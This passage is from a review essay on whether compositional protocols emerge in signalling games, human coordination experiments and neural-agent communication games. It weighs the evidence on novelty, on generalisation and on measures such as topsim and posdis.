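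When "aa" succeeds for a red circle, the urn for red triangles gains half a ball for each of "ab", "ac", "ba" and "ca". When "ab" then succeeds for a red square, the same urn gains half a ball for each of "aa", "ac", "bb" and "cb". Only "ac" has gained both times. If the agents have never met a red triangle, "ac" is now their most likely message for it, as a protocol where "a" in first place means red would require. No agent has an entry that links "a" to red. If each urn started with one ball for each of the nine messages, the chance of "ac" has risen only from 11 to 15 per cent, but every further success that fits the pattern adds to it.

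Franke proposed this as an early stage in a gradual process. Once simple agents behave in a roughly compositional way, learners that can make fuller use of the pattern have an advantage.

Freeborn objects that someone has to build the measure of similarity into the agents beforehand, and that this measure accounts for much of the result. In the red triangle example, the urns do favour "ac" only because we decided that objects are alike if they share a colour or shape and messages are alike if they share a symbol in the same position. A different measure would spread the half-balls elsewhere. Freeborn argues that in a more natural model, agents would discover the similarities for themselves. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute Franke's account, because every learner that generalises has to assume something about which cases are alike, as the table of examples showed. It is still unclear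 how much a learner must assume and where the assumption comes from.

Philosophers have also questioned whether receivers in these games understand the parts of a message. LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, argues that syntax alone can't give rise to compositionality in a signalling game. Freeborn illustrates the problem with an example from LaCroix's earlier work. One sender reports whether a professor is wearing a dress or a suit, another reports whether the outfit is red or blue, and the receiver has to identify the outfit. After they have learned to do this perfectly, the second sender replaces "red" with "rouge". A person who knows no French would still understand from "dress" that the professor is wearing a dress. The standard receiver has a separate urn for each pair of signals and has never received "rouge" with "dress", so it can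 only guess among all four outfits.

Picking one of four equally likely outfits takes two bits of information, and half of the outfits are red. The standard receiver loses both bits whenever the outfit is red, so it loses one bit on average. A receiver that understood the parts would still get one bit from the garment, so it would lose half a bit on average. In Freeborn's simulations, the standard receiver loses almost one bit.

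To fix this, Freeborn gives the receiver an urn for each individual signal and lets it add up the evidence. The urns for "red" and "dress" both favour the red dress, but "red" also favours the red suit and "dress" also favours the blue dress, so a receiver that chooses in proportion to the balls is right only half the time. Freeborn therefore adds a function that exaggerates differences in support, making the best-supported act much more likely. The agents then learn to communicate, and they lose only about half a bit of information when "red" is replaced.

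This receiver passes the test of partial understanding, but it would fail on a new combination. Suppose the professor never wears a blue suit during training. The urn for "blue" then gains balls only for the blue dress, and the urn for "suit" only for the red suit. When the receiver hears "blue" and "suit" together, it will choose one of these two familiar outfits, because it has a separate urn for each word but treats each outfit as a single act. To identify the blue suit, it would have to choose the colour and garment separately or, like Franke's agents, use the similarities between outfits.

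In *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*, Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020) add executive agents to a game with two senders and one receiver. According to Freeborn, these executives can lead each basic signal to stand for a single attribute if the task demands efficiency or each signal carries a payoff penalty. In that model, the pressure to be economical produces these single-attribute signals, even if the agents never encounter anything new.

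### Novelty in experiments with people

Experiments on people can show whether they use compositional language more when they have to describe new combinations, but not how the ability arose, since people already speak a compositional language. Selten and Warglien (2007), in *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, tested this with 152 participants, who worked in pairs at separate computers. Both partners saw the same list of figures, which differed in shape, in the mark inside the shape and sometimes in colour. Each participant assigned a string of letters to every figure. In each round, the computer chose a figure and made one partner the sender, and the message succeeded only if both had assigned the same string to that figure. Each then earned 10 talers, the experiment's currency, but the sender had to pay for the letters.

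In most sessions, figures stayed on the list once they had appeared, so pairs could practise on them. In the second session of one experiment, however, the computer presented 36 new combinations of a familiar shape, mark and colour in blocks of six, and used each combination only once. The instructions explained this in advance. Practising on individual figures or memorising their names was therefore useless.

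Five of the 17 pairs in this session developed a compositional code. They earned 635 talers on average, compared with 211 for the other 12 pairs, and each of the five earned more than any of the 12. Some of this gap may arise because pairs who coordinate well are more likely both to agree on a code and to earn money with it. Selten and Warglien therefore compared this session with the second session of another experiment, whose participants had as much experience but kept practising on a stable list. Because people changed partners between sessions, they compared groups that had never mixed with each other. A code with a grammar, meaning a regular principle behind it, appeared in four of the six groups with novelty and in one of the nine without. In the first session, before the conditions differed, the counts had been one of six and two of nine.

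This is the most direct evidence that novelty encourages people to build messages from parts, but it comes from only 15 groups. Selten and Warglien report that the difference is significant at the 2 per cent level, but the one-tailed test they name gives about 5 per cent when applied to their published counts. Twelve of the 17 pairs found no compositional code, even though they spoke a compositional language, knew what was coming and had money at stake.

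Compositional codes were rare when no new figures appeared. Across all the experiments, only 14 of 113 pairs finished with one, while 32 shared a code with no grammar and 66 shared no complete code. Arbitrary codes often did better on stable lists because pairs could give figures short names. Compositional codes had the advantage when the list grew. Five pairs had one before new figures arrived, and all five extended it to them. Another five pairs had a regular code of some other kind, such as one letter for the shape, repeated to show the mark, but none of these codes survived.

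The number of letters available also mattered. In one experiment, participants had only two letters at first and three later, so a compositional code would have had to use the same letter for a shape in one position and a mark in another. No pair adopted such a code, and only five of 19 pairs agreed on any complete code, compared with 28 of 57 pairs with more letters. Selten and Warglien conclude that people find it hard to devise codes that depend heavily on position.

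Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, gave groups of people a growing set of scenes to describe. Simon Kirby and colleagues had reported in 2015 that pairs who kept discussing a fixed set invented holistic names, and that compositional structure appeared only when new learners took over the language. Raviv and colleagues suspected that this was because the set was fixed and each person had only one partner. They formed six groups of four Dutch speakers, who changed partners every round. One partner typed invented words for a scene in which one of four unfamiliar shapes moved in some direction, and the other had to pick that scene out of eight. The game began with eight scenes and added three per round until there were 23. The shape in each scene had a different fill pattern, so participants could have named every scene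 by its pattern alone.

The groups' words became steadily more structured over eight rounds, with a form of topographic similarity reaching 0.6 in some groups. One participant called a particular shape moving up and to the right "hakima-hi-mwahp", where "hakima" was the shape, "hi" meant up and "mwahp" meant right. New scenes also became easier to name. The words people used for a scene in its first round and in the next had a similarity of 0.35 for scenes added in round two and 0.49 for those added in round six, as we would expect if people were applying an existing pattern.

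These groups had both a growing set of scenes and several partners, so either could have caused the increase in structure. To separate the two effects, Raviv and colleagues combined the six groups with 18 others, giving 144 people in groups of four or eight. Structure rose by about 0.04 for each additional partner. After they controlled for partners, the number of scenes made no detectable difference (p = 0.96).

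This result is only weak evidence against novelty as the main cause in their experiment. The number of partners differed between groups of four and groups of eight, but every group received new scenes on the same schedule. Because no group kept a fixed set of scenes, the analysis had little chance of separating the effect of new scenes from that of practice. Raviv and colleagues suggest testing each pressure alone, and note that a more extreme expansion of the set might have had a stronger effect. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Jonas Nölle and others in which pairs' silent gestures became more systematic when new meanings appeared. Even a clear effect of the growing set would have been hard to attribute to novelty, because 23 scenes are also harder to remember than eight.

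## Do neural agents need compositional protocols to generalise?

Neural networks begin without any language, so researchers can let pairs of them invent protocols and then test each pair on combinations it has not seen. Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020 that some pairs passed this test without a compositional protocol, so agents don't need one to pass.

### Large worlds

In their reconstruction game, objects had two to four attributes with four to 100 values each. For each combination of world, vocabulary size and message length, the researchers usually trained ten pairs of agents with different random starting weights. They then tested the pairs that scored above 99.9 per cent on the training objects, using the 10 per cent of objects held out from training.

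Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose with the number of possible objects (rank correlation 0.86). With two attributes of ten values each, agents that had mastered the 90 training objects failed on the other ten, and smaller networks did no better. With two attributes of 100 values each, many pairs of agents got nearly all the held-out objects right. For a given number of possible objects, using few attributes with many values or more attributes with fewer values made no significant difference.

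In a larger world, agents train on more objects and also see each value combined with more values of the other attribute. Each colour appears in training with about nine shapes in the ten-by-ten world and about 90 in the 100-by-100 world. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three worlds, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, and trained agents on 9,000 of them each time. Each value then appeared with about 90, 64 and 45 values of the other attribute, respectively, and accuracy on new objects fell from 92.7 to 66.7 and then 22.8 per cent. They conclude that agents generalise better when they see each value with a large share of the other attribute's values during training.

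Part of the drop may come from the channel, because messages always had three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. One position can name at most 100 values, so in the two larger worlds, with 140 and 200 values per attribute, each of the two attributes would have needed two positions. No protocol could therefore keep the attributes in separate positions. Still, research outside communication games supports the general point about coverage. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that standard networks learn to generalise across tasks with a compositional structure as data and network size grow, provided the training examples cover the range of tasks well enough.

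### Successful protocols with low scores

In each of 141 settings, Chaabouni and colleagues correlated the pairs' accuracy on new combinations with topsim, posdis and bosdis. At least one of these correlations was significant at the 1 per cent level in only four settings, about as many as chance alone would produce.

That evidence is limited. With ten pairs in a setting, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at this level, so the tests would have missed most moderate correlations. Accuracy also varied little in some settings, because pairs in the smallest worlds failed and pairs in the largest mostly succeeded.

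Protocols that generalised well varied widely in how compositional they were. In the 100-by-100 world, with three-symbol messages drawn from 100 symbols, protocols with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations had posdis scores from 0.02 to 0.72, bosdis scores from 0.03 to 0.4 and topsim scores from 0.11 to 0.64.

Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one protocol from this setting that had over 99 per cent accuracy and a posdis of 0.70. The third symbol in each message mostly gave attribute one and the second mostly gave attribute two. A tidy code would need only those two positions. To find out what the first symbol did, they shuffled the symbols in one position across all the messages, left the other two positions alone, and gave the altered messages to the trained receiver. They did the same with an equally accurate protocol that had a posdis of only 0.05. The table shows how often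 the receiver still got each attribute right.

| Position shuffled | Posdis 0.70: attribute one | Posdis 0.70: attribute two | Posdis 0.05: attribute one | Posdis 0.05: attribute two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| Second | 100% | 3% | 30% | 25% |
| Third | 1% | 100% | 15% | 20% |

In the first protocol, the receiver can work out most attribute values from the second and third symbols, but without a reliable first symbol it gets 11 per cent of the values of attribute one wrong and 31 per cent of those of attribute two. A reliable first symbol removes these errors for any attribute whose main symbol is also in place. The first symbol is almost useless alone. When the researchers shuffled the other two positions, the receiver got attribute one right 1 per cent of the time and attribute two 3 per cent.

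The sender used only 96 different symbols in the second position and 98 in the third, for attributes with 100 values each, so some symbols had to stand for more than one value. Suppose one symbol in the third position can mean scarlet or crimson. The receiver can use the first symbol to work out which is meant, much as "river" settles the meaning of "bank" in "river bank". Chaabouni and colleagues confirmed that the first symbol identified a value more clearly when the main symbol was more ambiguous.

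The positions in the protocol with a posdis of 0.05 don't divide up the attributes this way. Whichever position the researchers shuffled, the receiver lost most of the information about both attributes. But the agents extended this protocol to about 1,000 objects they had never practised on, so it can't be a lookup table. They must have relied on some regularity that Chaabouni and colleagues could not identify.

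### Is a compositional protocol enough?

From these protocols, Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that compositionality is not necessary for generalisation. They do call it sufficient, at least in its positional form, because none of the highly compositional protocols they found in this setting generalised badly. Across all their settings, 90 per cent of the protocols that scored above 0.5 on posdis reached 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 50 per cent for bosdis and 11 per cent for topsim.

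Only the figure for posdis supports the word "sufficient", and even there one protocol in ten fell short. High topsim did not guarantee generalisation. The counts also mix worlds of different sizes, and size strongly affects accuracy. Topsim and bosdis tend to be higher when the channel is small, and a small channel can only serve a small world, where agents rarely generalise. The 11 per cent may therefore reflect the small worlds that many high-topsim protocols came from. If high posdis scores came mostly from large worlds, the 90 per cent would overstate the effect of posdis.

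Chaabouni and colleagues also conclude that the need to generalise is not enough to make agents develop a compositional protocol. But the experiment used held-out objects only to test generalisation, so it doesn't show what agents would do if new combinations kept affecting their reward. The researchers did find that compositional protocols are easier for new receivers to learn.

### Languages written by hand

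Agents that invent a protocol together also adapt to each other, so it is hard to isolate the protocol's effect. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, avoided this by writing the sender's messages themselves and training only the receiver. Their objects had two attributes, *a* and *b*, with 31 values each, and they held out a fifth of the 961 objects.

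One language simply copied the two values into two symbols. The other sent their difference and their sum:

first symbol = (a − b) mod 31

second symbol = (a + b) mod 31

Here "mod 31" means counting restarts at 0 after 30. An object with the values 5 and 3 gets the symbols 2 and 8. To recover the 5, the receiver must in effect add the symbols and halve the result. Neither symbol alone gives any information about either value, so this language has a posdis of 0.

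Kharitonov and Baroni then varied what the receiver had to produce. In one task it had to give the original values, and in another their difference and sum. In a third, it had to give other arithmetic combinations of the values, which neither language expressed directly. The table shows the accuracy of one type of recurrent network on new objects. A second type gave nearly identical results.

| What the receiver must produce | Copying language | Difference-and-sum language |
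|---|---|---|
| Original values | 97% | 8% |
| Difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Other combinations | 0% | 0% |

Learning speed reversed in the same way. In the first task, the receiver needed about five passes through the data to master the training objects with the copying language and 20 with the other language. In the second task, it needed 20 with the copying language and between five and six with the other.

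They also had a receiver locate points inside a circle. One language gave each point's horizontal and vertical coordinates. The other gave its coordinates on axes rotated by 45 degrees, so that each symbol depended equally on both original coordinates. The receiver learned both languages about equally quickly and well, because a network's last layer can undo a rotation as easily as it can leave the coordinates unchanged.

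Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional language has no special benefit apart from the task it serves. Their results can also be read as more favourable to compositionality. In both successful cases in the table, each symbol supplies one of the answers the receiver has to give, so each language is compositional for its own task. In the ordinary reconstruction task, which Chaabouni and colleagues used, the copying language scores 97 per cent and the other language 8.

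This makes the invented protocol with a posdis of 0.05 more puzzling. Its receiver handled new objects almost perfectly, while a handwritten language with a similar score was nearly useless for the same kind of task. This is probably because the invented protocol came from joint training, which rewards a sender only for messages its own receiver can decode. The receiver also had about 9,000 training objects, compared with fewer than 800 for the handwritten language. Posdis doesn't distinguish an entangled code that a network can extend to new objects from one that it can't.

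### A test with a rare value

Michal Auersperger and Pavel Pecina answered both papers in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022). They accept that someone can always design a task that suits a non-compositional language, but doubt that such tasks are typical. The features that matter in one situation tend to recur in others, which is why languages have a word for water but not for "water and the wind is blowing".

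Auersperger and Pecina object mainly to the test set. When researchers hold out 10 per cent of 10,000 objects at random, each value in a new combination has already appeared with about 90 partners. A network may handle one more partner without having learned that values combine freely. They argue that compositionality should help with generalising from few examples, as people do when they use a new word in new combinations after meeting it once or twice.

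They therefore kept the world of two attributes with 100 values each and made one value, 0, rare. Only three training objects contained it: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The other 196 objects containing a 0 formed a hard test set. The agents also trained on 90 per cent of the objects without a 0, and the remaining 10 per cent formed an ordinary test set. The hard test is as if agents had seen mauve only once or twice and then had to describe mauve things of every other shape.

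Before letting agents invent their own codes, Auersperger and Pecina trained each agent separately on a handwritten compositional code. They compared the networks from the 2020 experiment with a modified design that uses attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on particular symbols in its input. Similar designs had done well on SCAN, a test in which networks must carry out new combinations of familiar commands. Every network was nearly perfect on ordinary held-out objects. On objects with the rare value, the original receiver scored 44 per cent and the modified one 100 per cent, while the original sender scored 83 per cent and the modified one 99 per cent. So even a flawless compositional code doesn't guarantee that the receiver will interpret new combinations correctly.

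They then ran the full game 20 times with each design.

| Network | Ordinary new objects | New objects with the rare value | Posdis | Topsim | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Modified | 98% | 42% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.11 |

No pair with a low posdis or a low topsim did well on the rare value, but many pairs with fairly high scores on these measures still failed. Auersperger and Pecina therefore reverse the 2020 conclusion and call compositionality necessary but not sufficient for generalisation.

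When agents failed, they usually got the other value right and replaced the 0 with the same wrong value, whatever the other value was. Pairs of agents that handled 0 in both attributes scored close to 100 per cent, and pairs that handled it in only one scored close to 50. These agents were treating the attributes separately, as a compositional protocol requires, but hadn't learned a reliable way to express or recognise 0. This is a simpler explanation than Bailey and colleagues' suggestion that agents in such cases may have settled on a system of concepts that fits the training data but doesn't extend to the test data.

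The evidence that compositionality is necessary is weaker. The original design never succeeded on the rare value, so every success came from the modified design, which also tended to produce higher posdis and topsim. The architecture could be responsible for both the successes and the higher scores. Auersperger and Pecina also calculated the scores from messages about the hard test objects, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues had used the training objects, so a sender with no consistent way of marking 0 would have both lower scores and lower accuracy. Auersperger and Pecina note that three examples may be too few for a network to learn a value at all. They were also surprised that the two designs differed on the ordinary test set, which they had expected to be insensitive to compositionality.

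### Photographs and a thousand candidates

Photographs, unlike coloured shapes and numbered values, don't come with a list of attributes. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) studied the question using 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet and 200,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA. They used a referential game in which the receiver had to find the target among as many as 1,024 candidates. Each message had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion different messages.

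Large differences between the ImageNet pairs appeared in hard tests but not in easy ones. With 16 candidates at test time, all the pairs scored above 99.7 per cent on new photographs. With 1,024 candidates, pairs trained with 64 candidates scored 87 per cent and pairs trained with 1,024 scored 96 per cent. Training on harder games had led to protocols that generalised better.

On the portraits, accuracy on new images rose from 74.5 to 89 per cent as the number of training candidates increased from 16 to 1,024, but topsim stayed at about 0.3. The correlation between topsim and accuracy was 0.09 for ImageNet and 0.08 for CelebA, and neither was significant. The topsim calculations used distances between a vision network's representations of the images. CelebA also has human labels for 40 attributes, such as glasses and blond hair, but calculating topsim from these labels produced no significant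 correlation either.

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The agents may combine unlabelled features, such as the shape of a forehead or the angle of a smile. Topsim's assumptions about distance may not suit realistic images. And with so many spare messages, the agents may use synonyms, which lower topsim. In all three cases, the protocols could have been compositional in a way that topsim can't detect.

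The researchers preferred a different measure, in which they froze a sender and trained new receivers to use its messages for another task, such as identifying the person in a portrait. Success at these tasks correlated above 0.9 with accuracy on new images. That makes it a good predictor, but it measures how much useful information the messages contain, not whether they have parts. Accuracy on new images is also a weaker test of generalisation than the one in the games with shapes, because a new photograph need not contain a new combination of features.

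A bigger change in the test images revealed much more about how well the agents generalised. When agents trained on ImageNet described the CelebA portraits without further training, their average accuracy fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Two pairs of agents whose ImageNet scores were within a quarter of a percentage point of each other scored 28 and 68 per cent on the portraits.

### Agents, measures and test sets

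The dispute over whether compositionality is necessary is mainly about measures and test sets. Whether it is sufficient depends more on the agents.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) uses the 2023 experiments on variation to argue against the usual measures of compositionality. Small and medium-sized networks reached nearly 98 per cent accuracy on an ordinary test and between 73 and 82 per cent on a harder one, with a posdis of only about 0.2. Conklin argues that the usual scores measure how regular a protocol is. Regularity stopped predicting generalisation late in training, so Chaabouni and colleagues may have missed the relation by looking only at pairs of agents that had finished training. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) accepts this analysis and suggests that neural agents and humans probably never differed on this point.

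The conclusion that agents need compositional protocols to generalise goes too far. Conklin treats successful generalisation as the sign that a language is compositional. By that definition, any language that generalises is compositional, whatever its messages look like. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the messages have meaningful parts, and that evidence can't depend on the generalisation test score.

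*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) looks for such evidence by searching for pieces of messages that regularly go with pieces of meaning. In the languages studied, each piece tended to express one basic meaning, which suggests a fair degree of compositionality. This result had no obvious relation to topsim. Gilberti and colleagues found that neural agents' languages, like human ones, tend to fuse grammatical attributes into a single marker. For example, the "-s" in the English word "walks" marks both person and number. Posdis penalises such a marker because it carries information about two attributes.

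Many of the protocols that seemed to generalise without being compositional would probably count as compositional under better measures, but perhaps not all. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), a single sender with four-symbol messages averaged 87.1 per cent on held-out cases, although only seven of 20 runs counted as compositional. Even if those seven scored 100 per cent, the other 13 must have averaged at least 80 per cent. With four senders, each seeing a different part of a sequence of frames, all 80 runs were compositional and accuracy averaged 98.3 per cent. The four senders together could send many more distinct messages, so the gain in accuracy may not be due to compositionality alone.

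The test set determines how much structure an agent needs. A network that has seen a value with 90 of its 100 possible partners in training can handle the remaining ten with messages that no human can divide into parts. If it has seen only two or three examples, it has to treat the value as a unit that can combine with any partner, and the only networks that managed this in the invented languages had fairly high posdis and topsim scores. The 2020 and 2022 results are therefore compatible, since random held-out combinations rarely require compositionality but rare values probably do.

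The agents matter because a receiver may not use a protocol's parts, even when those parts are clear. The standard receiver in Freeborn's simulations didn't use them, and neither did the recurrent receiver that learned a perfect compositional code but still misread more than half of the objects with the rare value.

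## Do tasks that call for general descriptions produce compositional protocols?

In an ordinary referential game, the receiver has to find one picture, so the sender can succeed by conveying any detail that sets it apart, without mentioning colour or shape. Several researchers have therefore changed the game so that the sender succeeds only by describing what the target shares with other things.

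*Internal and external pressures on language emergence* (Rodríguez Luna, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) shows that agents can win the ordinary game without fully describing the object. Each picture contained a circle, square or triangle, in one of three colours and two sizes, somewhere on a three-by-three grid. The receiver chose among four pictures. If the distractors are independent random draws, a sender that gives only the object's position would win 85 per cent of the time, because few distractors share it, and one that gives only the colour would win 60 per cent. The trained agents won 99 per cent of rounds. A separate network, trained to read the attributes off their messages, recovered the row and column 98 per cent of the time but the shape only 56 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

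### Different views of the same object

Rodríguez Luna and colleagues made position useless by showing the receiver the same object in a different cell of the grid. The separate network could then recover colour and size every time and shape 84 per cent of the time, but its guesses about position fell to chance. The agents won 91 per cent of rounds. The best possible score was about 92 per cent, because a distractor sometimes shows the same kind of object. In another version, only the brightness differed between the two pictures, so position was still useful, and the messages conveyed shape no better than before.

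Topsim rose a little, from 0.31 in the ordinary game to 0.38 with moved objects and 0.35 with changed brightness. The researchers then retrained the agents without red triangles, blue squares and green circles, and tested them on these. Accuracy was 60 per cent in the ordinary game, 71 with changed brightness and only 33 with moved objects, against 25 by chance. (With an added penalty on long messages, the brightness version did worse than the ordinary game.)

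These scores measure different abilities. In the ordinary and brightness games, agents can pick out a blue square by its position, which is familiar even if blue squares are not. With moved objects, they have to describe the object itself, and they scored below the 47 per cent they would have achieved by reliably conveying its size alone. They had learned to mention the right attributes but not to combine them in new ways, perhaps because each colour had appeared with only two shapes in training.

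Feng, An and Lu (2023), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, had more success in a larger world. Their pictures showed two objects, drawn from five kinds, in one of four spatial relations, such as one above the other. They held out 20 of the 100 combinations from training. One set of agents trained on a single fixed picture of each combination. A second set saw many pictures that varied in the objects' size, rotation and place, but the sender and receiver always got the same picture of the target. In a third set, the sender and receiver got separately generated pictures of the target. When tested on separate pictures of the held-out combinations, only the third set generalised, with an average accuracy of nearly 80 per cent. Its protocols also had the highest topsim.

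That test favours agents that have practised matching different pictures. But Feng and colleagues also trained new receivers to identify the new combinations from the senders' messages, which removes this advantage. The new receivers reached 91 per cent with senders trained on separate pictures, 33 per cent with senders trained on fixed pictures, and 32 per cent with senders trained on varied but shared pictures. So the messages became general when the two agents saw different pictures, and variety alone didn't help.

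Feng and colleagues also gave both agents a vision network already trained to represent different pictures of the same combination similarly. The agents did well in training but generalised poorly. The researchers suggest that the network made the two pictures look almost the same to the agents, so the sender could go back to using incidental detail.

### Sets of objects

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, gave the sender a set of targets to describe. In the set-reference game, both agents see the same pictures, which might include ten different red triangles and ten distractors. The sender knows which pictures are targets, and the receiver must decide separately whether each one is a target. In the concept game, the agents see different examples, so the message has to apply to red triangles that the sender has never seen.

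Sets can also express concepts that a single object can't. A blue circle alone doesn't show whether the sender means "blue", "circle" or both. The ordinary game had 30 concepts, each combining one of six colours with one of five shapes. The set games had 312, including "red", "not grey" and "blue or rectangle". Mu and Goodman held out a fifth of the concepts in each game. They also used photographs of birds, with species as the concepts in the set games.

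The table gives the receiver's accuracy on new concepts, where guessing would score 50 per cent. It also gives the adjusted mutual information between messages and concepts, which is 1 if every concept has one message of its own and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

| Game | Shapes: accuracy | Shapes: mutual information | Birds: accuracy | Birds: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
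| Set-reference | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

Senders in the ordinary game used many different messages for red triangles, depending on the picture. When these agents played the concept game with the same 30 colour–shape pairs, they scored exactly 50 per cent. Agents trained on the set-reference game scored 90 per cent in the concept game. Describing sets had therefore made their messages general, even though sender and receiver had always seen the same pictures during training.

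However, general messages need not have parts. A holistic protocol with 312 unrelated names would get a perfect mutual information score, so topsim is more relevant here. When the agents described single coloured shapes, topsim was 0.00 for those trained on the ordinary game, 0.42 for the set-reference game and 0.63 for the concept game. Over the full range of concepts, it was only 0.12 for the set-reference game and 0.09 for the concept game. These scores may be low partly because the distance measure compares concepts as written formulas. It treats "red" and "not red" as similar because they differ by one word, even though their meanings are opposite.

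Larger sets led to higher topsim in both games and with both kinds of picture, which suggests that the task had an effect. But agents could still take shortcuts. With pictures of shapes, they easily got stuck at about 83 per cent accuracy by attending to colour and ignoring shape, so Mu and Goodman made the senders choose some symbols at random to keep them exploring. Mu and Goodman also picked distractors on which these shortcuts would fail, such as red circles and blue triangles when the concept was "red and triangle". The agents still did not find the best available protocol, since a receiver trained on the written formulas scored 99.8 per cent on new concepts.

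### Do "and", "or" and "not" combine systematically?

Mu and Goodman tested this by trying to reconstruct the sender's messages from parts. For each of the 11 colours and shapes, they trained a small language model to imitate the sender's messages. Another network then learned to turn a message for "red" and a message for "triangle" into one for "red and triangle". They trained similar networks for "or" and "not". They then used the networks to build messages for combinations held out of this training, and gave these messages to the original receiver.

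| Messages given to the receiver | Set-reference game | Concept game |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's own | 86% | 84% |
| Reconstructed from parts | 65% | 70% |
| The sender's messages for the most similar other concept | 56% | 56% |
| Random messages from the sender | 50% | 50% |

The reconstructed messages worked better than borrowed ones, so the protocols had some regularity that extended to new combinations. The scores pool "and" with "or", so we can't tell from them whether one was more systematic than the other. The gap between reconstructed and original messages could mean that the protocols were irregular or that the networks missed a regularity. One sender's message for yellow triangles combined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for green triangles used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

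The test cannot show whether "not" is systematic, because there were too few negated colours and shapes to learn from, and the network for "not" failed to generalise even when Mu and Goodman gave it perfectly compositional formulas. This is a pity, because negation would have been a richer kind of compositionality than the overlap of two sets.

### When only some attributes matter

People say "the circle" when only one circle is in sight and "the red circle" when there are several. Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022), in *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, built a game around this behaviour. The sender receives a list of an object's attribute values and a second list that marks each attribute as relevant or irrelevant. The receiver's target matches the object on the relevant attributes and has random values for the others. Most distractors nearly match the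 target, so leaving out a relevant attribute can leave the receiver unable to tell the target from a distractor, and mentioning an irrelevant one can mislead the receiver.

Agents learned the game in worlds with three to five attributes of four to 16 values each. They handled new objects almost perfectly when there were many attributes. They found it harder when a familiar value first appeared with other attributes marked irrelevant, but accuracy still reached 94 per cent in a world with four attributes of eight values. Senders left out irrelevant attributes by shortening the message or repeating a relevant symbol. In most worlds they also seemed to use one to three symbols to mean "irrelevant", although the game didn't require such a symbol.

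Average topsim was 0.42, bosdis 0.41 and posdis 0.12, so symbols tended to stand for particular values wherever they appeared in the message. Ohmer and colleagues suggest that agents reuse symbols because the same value comes up in many objects and at many levels of detail. This resembles Plotkin and Nowak's argument that words for parts spread because they are relevant more often. But the comparison with ordinary games relies on earlier studies, not on an ordinary game played by the same agents. The direct comparison was between types of distractor, and agents conveyed more irrelevant information and named general concepts less consistently when fewer of the distractors were near misses.

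### Basic concepts first, then combinations

*CTD* ("Composition through Decomposition"; Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) reports the highest scores of any of these studies. Its training has two steps.

In the first step, the sender sees at least two targets that share exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its internal representations of them and compares the average with a codebook, a fixed number of learnable vectors that serve as its words. It sends the closest word, and the receiver uses it to pick out a blue object from a set of candidates. Training rewards success and pulls the averaged representation and the chosen word towards each other. The two targets differ in shape, so "blue" is the only concept a single word can usefully convey.

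In the second step, the targets share several concepts, and the sender sends several words, the closest ones in the same codebook. Carmeli and colleagues tested the agents on combinations that had not appeared in training. They also tested agents that had only the first step and agents that skipped it. The second number in each cell of the table is the concept-best-matching score, which is 1 when every word matches one human concept.

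| Objects | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five attribute values | 25%, 0.25 | 100%, 1.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes in different places | 26%, 0.47 | 81%, 1.00 | 99%, 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41%, 0.58 | 89%, 0.96 | 81%, 0.95 |
| QR codes for five attribute values | 98%, 0.17 | 48%, 0.52 | 95%, 0.17 |

The middle column is striking because these agents had never practised describing combinations. The last row is an exception because each five-part description fits only one QR code, so in the second step both agents see the same picture and can use incidental detail again. The agents succeeded on nearly all new codes with words that matched no human concept well, which is another case of generalisation without recognisable compositionality. On photographs of everyday scenes, Carmeli and colleagues found the results less conclusive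 and the protocols less compositional.

Agents that skipped the first step also had a codebook but did badly, so the codebook alone didn't produce the structure. The first step also needed several targets. When Carmeli and colleagues used only one target in that step, with lists of attribute values, accuracy barely fell but compositionality scores dropped almost to random levels. The two steps didn't consistently help with two other kinds of channel, so the method needs both the codebook and the grouped examples.

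Most of the structure, however, came from the training setup. Carmeli and colleagues made the number of words equal to the number of concepts, matched the message length to the number of concepts in a description, and grouped the training examples by one concept at a time. The agents worked out which word would stand for blue, but the grouping had already determined that blue should have a word. Combining words then meant listing the closest ones in any order. Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a set of basic concepts, and propose having the sender discover that set.

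Bailey and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Korbak and others that used a similar sequence. A receiver first learned from two senders, one that named colours and one that named shapes. A new sender then learned to name both for this receiver. The resulting protocols generalised better and had higher topsim than those of agents without this preparation. Here too, the researchers had separated the attributes in advance.

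### Pressure or design?

Some of these effects are due to the task. When Feng and colleagues gave the agents different views instead of the same picture, and changed nothing else, the messages went from nearly useless to informative for a new receiver. But only attributes that stay the same between the two views are worth mentioning, so by choosing what would vary, the researchers also chose which attributes the agents would name. This is less artificial than it sounds, because real objects also move and appear in different light. Ohmer and colleagues gave their agents more help, since the sender received the attributes already separated and a list of those that mattered.

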